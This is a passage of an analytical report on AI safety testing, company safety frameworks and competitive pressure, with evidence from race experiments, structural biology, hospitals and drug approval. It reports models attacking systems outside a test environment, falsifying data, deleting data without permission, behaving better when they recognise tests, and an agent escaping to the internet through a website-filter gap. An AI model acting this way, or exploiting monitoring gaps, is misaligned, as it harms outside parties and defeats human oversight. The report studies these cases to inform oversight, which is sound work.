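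METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared. METR was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But OpenAI's monitoring missed the Hugging Face attack the following month. METR had warned that future models might learn to escape detection, but this attack went undetected because of a simple gap in the monitoring. An outside tester who depends on the company's account of its own controls can easily miss such a gap, however long the test lasts.

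After these incidents, UK AISI built a new test that put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where the internet seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could design this test because it already knew what had gone wrong with other models. Before the first such incident, somebody would have had to imagine the failure, and that kind of work is among the first things testers cut when they have only a few days.

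Overall, these cases support giving experts more time to explore unexpected behaviour and build new tests. They give much less support to a rule that every test should last longer. None shows that an extra week with outside testers would have prevented the harm.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it realises it is being tested. Testers look for this in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra mentioned it in 51% of samples.

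Apollo had three days to test Astra, which was enough time for many runs. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence in either direction, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

Running more tests cannot correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real sessions but only 0.1% of test sessions. A thousand test sessions would produce about one failure, and 100,000 would produce about 100. The larger test gives a more precise estimate, but it is still ten times too low.

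A model's silence about being tested isn't reliable evidence that it is unaware of the test, either. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in only 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It may have been less aware of the tests, or its awareness may have been harder to detect. The second part of Mowshowitz's review quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use even when it does not say so.

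UK AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then gone beyond their instructions. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation could therefore still do damage if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

More realistic tests are a partial solution. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra continue them from the middle, with simulated tools. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of these cases. It took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without permission, about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was slightly larger when OpenAI counted only the cases where neither model showed signs of recognising a test. This is better evidence than Apollo's low rates, although OpenAI ran the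 test itself and a model may notice more than it writes down.

METR argues that testing before a release cannot show whether a model has merely become better at evading the company's monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to internal systems. Some of METR's newer work is not tied to a launch. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, working out how a hostile Claude might secretly run copies of itself there. A company under pressure to launch has less reason to cut this kind of study short, because it doesn't delay a product.

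### How to find out whether shorter tests are less safe

Companies could start by publishing when each tester received a model, which version it was, how many hours the testers worked, and which planned tests they skipped. Readers could then tell whether a week of testing meant 20 experts working full time or two people waiting for access. These details would reveal little to competitors.

The number of serious problems found each week would be more useful still. Here is an invented example for two models.

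| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| Model B | 12 | 11 | 12 | 35 |

Testers have found 35 problems in each model, but model A is closer to ready. If the number of problems found in A keeps halving each week, only about five more remain. Testers will probably find another dozen in model B next week, and the figures give no basis for estimating how many remain after that. A company that launched both models after three weeks would be taking a much larger risk with B.

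UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 looks more like model B, because the institute expected further testing to reveal additional universal jailbreaks. OpenAI was fixing the reported flaws between rounds, so each round tested a somewhat stronger system, but testers had not stopped finding new flaws by the time the model went on sale.

One way to measure whether testing time matters is to continue the same tests on the same model for four weeks after its launch and count the serious problems that a longer testing period would have caught. This is fairer than comparing the number of problems in models with long and short testing periods, because companies have reason to spend longer on the models that worry them most, so longer testing could appear to be associated with more dangerous models. OpenAI already tests its models after launch, so it may have much of this information.

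Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors could provide more evidence. The wait is partly meant to give researchers time to study each model, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). If Anthropic recorded what the researchers found each day, outsiders could see how much a company would have missed by stopping after three days.

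## Whether frameworks have held when holding to them was costly

A safety framework constrains a company if it leads the company to do something expensive that it would not otherwise have done. If a framework requires a four-week wait before a launch, but the product has faults that would take three weeks to fix anyway, the framework accounts for only one week of the delay. If the company wrote the rule after seeing the repair schedule, the framework may not account for even that week.

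Few public cases come close to passing this test. The best documented is OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026.

### How OpenAI slowed Astra

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided one workload at a time what could resume.

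Astra took no part in that attack. But on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, and announced this the next day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) quoted Altman as writing that the company needed "a little longer" to release the model safely, "but hopefully not too long".

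| What OpenAI held back | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July attack | The attack |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Two weeks | The attack, though OpenAI at first cited Astra's abilities too |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August | The possible Critical rating |
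| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Higher safety and security standards for training |
| Astra's release | Until 3 September | Protection against attacks by users and by the model itself |

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power it uses. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

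OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a release date. Astra went on sale two days later.

The safeguards also made the product worse for some customers. OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and warned that the monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

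OpenAI has not published its original planned launch date, so the cost of the delay is hard to estimate. The possible Critical rating can have delayed the launch by at most 27 days, the time between the announcement and the release. At the earlier hypothetical rate of $2 billion a month, a 27-day delay would cost $1.8 billion. If OpenAI had always planned to launch around the start of September, the delay cost it almost nothing.

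### What the framework required at the Critical level

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI described only the standard for High in detail and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the August slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, and continued smaller training runs that met them.

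OpenAI can defend this because its duty to halt lasts only until it has specified a Critical standard. In August it wrote new requirements and put them in place before restarting its largest run, and it did not rate Astra Critical until September. On this reading, OpenAI never had a Critical model without a standard to apply to it. It also followed the part of the framework that calls for extra safeguards during development as soon as the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

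A company can avoid the halt by finishing its standard before its rating, which weakens this defence. OpenAI kept developing Astra during the 25 days it treated the model as possibly Critical.

OpenAI was also still working on the expected update to its framework when Astra went on sale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, so it broke no firm promise, but the public had no Critical standard by which to judge the launch.

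About 16 months before Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI had therefore accepted a duty to act, but it decided what that duty required after it had seen what Astra could do. A company in that position will tend to write a standard that its model can meet, though the standard could still be a good one. OpenAI built a test based on the July attack. The test gives a model very hard or impossible hacking tasks, and the model can cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept Astra off the market if the model had failed.

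### How much of the slowdown the framework explains

The July attack probably explains more of the training pause than the framework does. In August, OpenAI told Axios that the new measures were part of a general tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the attack. In September, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the attack to strengthen its systems. Both statements can be true, but any company whose models had just broken into another firm's computers would have had to stop and repair its controls.

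The best evidence for the framework's influence is the difference between OpenAI's rules for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High. After the attack, OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. Once it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and put Astra under its strictest security rules. The attack alone does not explain why OpenAI set stricter rules for Astra than for Sol.

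A sensible company might have treated a model that was better at hacking more strictly even without a framework. But the framework required OpenAI to test for this level of ability, and OpenAI had publicly defined the level before anyone knew which model would reach it. That made the results harder to ignore.

Government pressure is another possible reason for the delay. Officials had already made Anthropic withdraw two models in June and had slowed the release of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes lawmakers stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it released a model that could break into well-protected systems before government agencies had tested it.

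Public alarm is a weaker explanation. It would explain a general show of caution, but not why OpenAI put special limits on a model that had done nothing wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all faced alarm after disclosing break-ins by their models within about two weeks, yet Meta does not seem to have paused anything in response. However, Meta's model was already on sale, so it had no launch to postpone.

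OpenAI may also have needed time to finish the product or find enough computing power to run it. About a week after the launch, it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Pausing a training run frees chips to serve customers, so a company short of computing power has more reason to pause. However, OpenAI restarted its largest run six days before the launch, when it would have wanted those chips for customers. This suggests that the shortage was not the main reason for pausing the run.

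OpenAI says the framework guided it in an earlier case. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it strengthened safeguards and expanded its tests. But OpenAI does not mention delaying a launch, so this is better evidence that it prepared than that it made an expensive decision to follow the framework.

The framework therefore deserves some credit in the Astra case, mainly for the extra restrictions on that model and perhaps for part of the delay in its release.

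### The September pause and OpenAI's safety cases

On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's launch, an agent in training reached the internet when it should have had only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that filters website names and used it to contact a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days.

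OpenAI explained the pause by citing its safety case for the training, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Once the model had reached the internet, the safety case no longer justified continuing. The main practical advantage of a safety case over a general promise to minimise risk is that it lists what has to be true for the work to be safe, so staff can tell when a fault is serious enough to stop.

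The order of events is also more convincing than in August. OpenAI had announced its rule for stopping suspicious runs a month before this incident. Stopping the affected run was in keeping with that rule, and the wider pause went well beyond it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI later said pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. But a second escape so soon after July would have been very damaging if OpenAI had carried on as usual, so it had a strong reason to stop even without a written safety case.

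On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves.

The rules that followed on 18 November are more specific. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models now train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

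These rules are sensible and already in place. If OpenAI finds a serious problem at one of the reviews and delays a profitable launch, it will be much easier to credit the rules than it was with Astra. Rules about training are easier to keep under competitive pressure than rules about release. An offline training environment is expensive to build but adds little time per model, whereas each failed review could delay a launch by weeks.

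### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He was prepared to extend it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

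The six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival. Amodei puts the usual American lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months, and the delay would use up 12% to 23% of that.

The real loss could be smaller. If OpenAI's pauses set it back by four weeks in the same period, Anthropic would lose only two weeks against OpenAI. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI had slowed down by about as much as Anthropic, which would leave their relative positions unchanged. A late start to pretraining also doesn't have to delay the finished model by the same amount, because researchers can use the time to find faster ways to train it.

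Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is much less of a burden, because research continues with the older model. If a new model would make research 20% faster, the wait sets researchers back by 2.3 days. The wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic decides which models do.

In the passage announcing the six-week delay, Amodei described it as a recent decision to require a higher standard and did not mention any threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay only in narrow circumstances. So although the delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make a large sacrifice, it is poor evidence that the framework was the reason.

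Anthropic also made an expensive decision before it had its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. That earlier delay makes OpenAI's slowing of Astra less novel than some coverage suggested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, wrote that it might be the first time a leading company had slowed down over what its own AI could do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) makes the narrower, more defensible claim that it may be the first public case of a company slowing a model specifically over cyberattacks.

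A company with cautious leaders may not need a framework to make it delay a release. But those leaders can change their minds or be replaced, and a delay they chose freely does not commit the company to another. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April, the main public case of the company holding a finished model back from general sale, likewise does not commit it to doing so again.

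Some readers of StanislavKrym's post suspected other motives for the six-week delay. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. This is hard to rule out, because outsiders have little except Amodei's word for what schedule Anthropic had set before. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. A third noted that the delay would end around the time the new Congress is seated, but offered no evidence of a connection.

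Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Announcing it before the share offering would have been a better way to impress investors with the company's caution. Anthropic had a reason to wait if it feared that investors would worry about its lead. That might explain the timing of the announcement, but it is a weak explanation for the delay itself, which brought the company no obvious financial gain.

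### Releases that critics call breaches

No comparable pause at Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek appears to be on record. These companies may have delayed models without announcing it, but a company that gives up sales for safety usually wants people to know, so their silence is some evidence that long delays have been rare.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several more public cases of companies allegedly breaking their own rules. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, collected these cases.

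| Company and model | The company's rule | The complaint | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | Do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | The model scored 71.9%, and xAI released it a week after publishing the rule | The rule did not apply to a model designed for coding |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Add safeguards against misalignment to models rated High in cybersecurity | OpenAI released the model without them | The rule applies only to models that can also work independently for long periods |
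| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | Test again after a "material increase in performance" | Google published no new risk tests, although a reasoning score rose far above that of Gemini 3 Pro | Existing tests applied, and extra tests confirmed that the model was safe |

The xAI case is the clearest because the limit is a number. Gallagher replies to xAI that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it can act as a coding agent. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. The rule may have led xAI to make that model more honest, or only to work on its test score.

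The complaint against Google relies more on inference. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think spends more computing power on each problem, which may explain some of the improvement. But a week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which made The Midas Project suspect that Deep Think had already been running on it. If so, Google gave customers a new frontier model for seven days while citing tests of the old one.

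### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI agrees with its critics on the main facts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, so the rating was a precaution. OpenAI does not claim to have met the full standard for protection against misalignment, and it told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that it did not have to.

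OpenAI argues that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and that the safeguards are necessary only when High ability in cybersecurity occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It used indirect tests to conclude that the model lacked this autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the world on tests of completing tasks independently.

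The framework's text mostly supports the critics. The words "in conjunction with" appear in its explanation of why High ability in cybersecurity is dangerous, but the adjacent list of required safeguards has no such condition. That list requires protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside OpenAI and protection against misuse for release to customers. If OpenAI broke the misalignment requirement, it probably did so through its own staff's use of the model rather than by selling it.

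The framework's appendix contains a better defence. One accepted way for OpenAI to show that it has controlled the risk of misalignment is to show that a model cannot carry out the harmful tasks by itself. A model without long-range autonomy could therefore meet the requirement, but OpenAI would have to prove that lack of autonomy with tests, and its indirect tests may not have been strong enough. The critics have a good case that OpenAI owed more evidence than it gave, although they have not shown that the model was dangerous.

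Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained, in a post that Nolan quotes, that OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by clarifying the framework before the launch. The model was part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding, and the company adopted the reading of the framework that let it launch without further work. People who think competition outweighs the framework would expect this.

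California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so the case could have been an early test of the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have settled the matter.

Future disputes may be harder to bring under the law because some companies now keep separate documents for legal compliance. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published one shortly before SB 53 took effect, and that it defines risk levels without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which appeared three months after the Codex dispute, covers released models but only some internal use. A company could break a detailed promise in its main framework and still comply with the vaguer document that the law enforces.

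Competition can also affect the rating. Holden Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but an outsider who saw only a low rating could not tell whether pressure had influenced it. While it still had work to do, OpenAI announced that Astra might be rated Critical, which counts in its favour.

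### Records that would show why companies waited

Many of the records needed to explain these delays should already exist. OpenAI's framework commits it to documenting the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary.

| Question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the possible Critical rating delay Astra's release? | OpenAI's planned launch dates before and after 6 August |
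| Did OpenAI write its Critical standard to suit Astra? | Dated drafts of the standard, with Astra's test results at each date |
| Did officials ask OpenAI to wait? | Its correspondence with the government in July and August |
| How much did the training pauses cost? | Logs showing whether the chips stood idle or did other useful work |
| Would Anthropic have started pretraining in January anyway? | Its training schedule from before the decision |
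| Did the share offering affect Anthropic's delay? | The date of the decision, and what managers and directors discussed at the time |

The planned launch dates would be the most useful evidence. Suppose OpenAI had planned to release Astra on 12 August and, the day after the advisory group saw the test results, postponed the release to September. The framework would then deserve much of the credit for a delay of about three weeks, unless the correspondence showed that officials had asked for the delay. If OpenAI had always planned to release Astra in early September, the framework changed how it prepared for the launch but not the release date.

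Companies will not want to publish all of this, because launch plans and training schedules would help their rivals. The evaluators who now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic could examine the records instead. OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment with the evaluators in advance, so it would have to agree to include release decisions as well as models. The evaluators could then report how many days a launch moved after a rating, and why, without revealing anything about how the model works.

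## Whether competitors under pressure take more risk: experiments and other industries

AI companies publish little about how they make decisions under pressure. Researchers have learned more from experiments with simplified races, where they can record every choice, and from other competitive fields, where they can measure the results.

### A race for a two-pound prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. They analysed the choices of 338 players.

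In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see what the other chose. Safe moves a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player also earns 1 point if both choose Safe, or 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players are level, they split the prize.

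A winner who chose Unsafe can lose all their earnings. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20% chance of losing everything. The loser keeps the points from each round and runs no risk.

The table shows a player's expected earnings, calculated from these rules, in a nine-round race where both players stick to one choice.

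| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player chooses Unsafe, rival chooses Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player chooses Safe, rival chooses Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the two higher maximums, the players do best if both stay Safe. But a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe every time earns slightly more by doing the same, even at 90%. A single Unsafe choice is also tempting because, against a rival who always chooses Safe, it wins the race by half a step, with only a 10% chance of losing everything at the highest maximum.

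From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. The difference between the 10% group and the others is weak evidence that danger matters at all, because the researchers added that group later and recruited it from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups.

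The rival's last move better predicted what a player would do. Suppose a player who has just chosen Safe would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had also chosen Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe instead, the main analysis puts that chance at about 65%. But some pairs may be more reckless than others, which would make the two players' choices look linked even if neither was reacting to the other. In a second analysis that allowed for such differences, the figure was 57%, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

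The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

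Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, come closer to answering that. Participants often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward, though the results varied with the rules.

Players took these risks even though they would bear the whole loss, and an AI company that can leave part of the harm to the public has less reason to hold back. But a company might also be more cautious, because it has far more than £2 to lose and its managers have weeks to think and colleagues who can object. Players could also see exactly how much risk their rival had taken, whereas AI companies mostly have to guess.

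### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the race against copies of themselves and compared the first five rounds with the human results (*Humans Are More Diverse*).

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
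| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

The models behind these averages played very differently from one another. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is the best policy for two players who can rely on each other to do the same. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time at 10% and still did so 54% of the time at 90%.

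A short description of the executive the model was playing had an even larger effect. Changing it from the most cautious of six versions to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' appetite for risk in an earlier gambling task, however, had almost no relation to how they raced.

The models may not have followed the game very well. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not in the table, understood the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but a low share of Unsafe choices could still reflect the word "unsafe" in the instructions as much as any weighing of the risk.

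The study also included races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose, but the payoffs also changed, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

These results are not evidence about how companies behave, because a model in a game has no investors, customers or staff to answer to. They would be relevant if a company let AI agents decide how much testing a new model needs, because the choice of agent, or one sentence in its instructions, might affect the decision more than the new model's actual danger does. Five of the seven models come from their makers' smaller and cheaper lines, so the strongest current models could behave differently.

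### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this field to measure how racing affects quality. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data, so they could compare thousands of projects without relying on subjective judgments.

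Their analysis covers 20,434 structures. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from. They expected the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals, and compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Promising structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to have teams racing to complete them, from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner. Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the range to about the bottom quarter. Promising structures were also of lower quality when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing popular proteins does not fully explain the difference.

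Promising proteins might also be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein compared other scientists with publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had much less reason to race, and they spent slightly longer on promising proteins. The comparison suggests that competition itself shortened the work on promising structures by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. This is the better estimate of the effect of rivalry, though it assumes that promising proteins were equally difficult for both kinds of scientist.

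Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. They told half that another team was almost certainly doing the same work, and the other half that this was very unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months, and the second in 17. But the first group's score for the checks they planned was only 3.4% lower. For the most demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment, the drop was between 5% and 10%.

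So the scientists expected to cut their time by about a third and their checks by far less. They may have planned to work longer hours or drop less important work, or they may not have wanted to admit how many checks they would skip. If AI companies behave similarly, cutting a testing period by a third might reduce the safety work by less than a third. Scientists in most of the other fields that Hill and Stein surveyed, from ecology to physics, gave similar answers.

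The reward for winning these races is fairly modest. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention. If scientists rush for a reward of that size, companies competing for billions of dollars have a much stronger reason to rush.

No regulator has to approve a protein structure, and anyone can see the measures of its quality. Scientists rushed anyway, which suggests that publishing test results would not be enough to stop AI companies from doing the same. The harm from rushing is very different in the two fields. A poor structure mostly wastes other scientists' time and money, and later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by redoing the work. Hill and Stein estimate that those improvements have cost between $1.5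 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. If an AI release helped to start an epidemic, repeating the tests properly would not undo the harm.

### Hospitals competing for patients

English hospitals have competed under two sets of rules, with opposite results. Between 1991 and 1997, they competed on price and on how many patients they treated. The economist Carol Propper found higher death rates where competition was stronger, according to the University of Bristol's *Focusing healthcare competition on quality not price*. In 2006, the government brought competition back but set the prices itself, and quality rose.

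*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied 162 hospitals before and after the 2006 change. Patients in areas where hospitals could compete more became less likely to die and spent less time in hospital, and treating them cost no more. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) found that deaths from heart attacks also fell faster in the more competitive areas. The size of the benefit is less certain. *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* (Nesvisky) reported an early estimate of 3,354 years of life saved, and the university later gave 4,791.

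Propper and her colleagues attributed the earlier failure to the difficulty buyers had in judging quality. They told Medical Xpress (2010) that hospitals in the 1990s "competed vigorously on waiting times" and neglected the parts of care that are harder to measure. Fixed prices later stopped hospitals from competing on price, which gave them more reason to compete on quality. But patients also gained the right to choose between several hospitals, and the government published information about how good each one was, so fixed prices may explain only part of the improvement.

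AI companies today look more like the hospitals of the 1990s, because their customers can compare prices and launch dates more easily than safety. A legal minimum testing period could work somewhat like a fixed price, because no company could get ahead by testing for less time. But it would not make companies compete to be safer. Patients have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous hospital because they would suffer the harm themselves. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model the attacker used, so customers would have much less reason to pay for a safer one.

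### Drug companies and the speed of approval

American drug companies compete fiercely, but none can sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A company that learns of a rival's progress still has to finish its own trials. The pressure to be quick therefore falls partly on the FDA.

A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for its reviews. An article for emergency doctors, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, reports that the median approval time was 29 months in 1987 and fell to 17 months within two years of the law. The article also says the agency came to depend on the companies' money.

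Faster drug reviews seem to miss more problems. *Special FDA designations for drug development* describes research that found drugs given a faster "priority" review were twice as likely to need label changes after approval. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* cites evidence linking shorter reviews of new drugs to more FDA safety action later.

But priority drugs also helped patients much more. The median gain was 0.175 years of healthy life, or about 64 days, compared with less than three days for drugs under standard review. The FDA gives priority to drugs that promise a large improvement. These are often newer kinds of drugs whose side effects doctors know less about, so the extra label changes may have little to do with the speed of the review. Even if speed was the cause, many patients may have been better off getting the drug early.

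These figures compare fast and slow reviews, not drugs with many rivals and drugs with few, so they are poor evidence about competition. They are a better guide to what might happen if AI companies needed a licence for each release. Companies could press officials to finish testing sooner, and an agency funded by the companies' fees might find it hard to refuse. The FDA can correct an early mistake by changing a label or taking a drug off the market. An AI regulator could make similar corrections, except to models whose weights people had already downloaded.

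### What a direct study of AI companies would need

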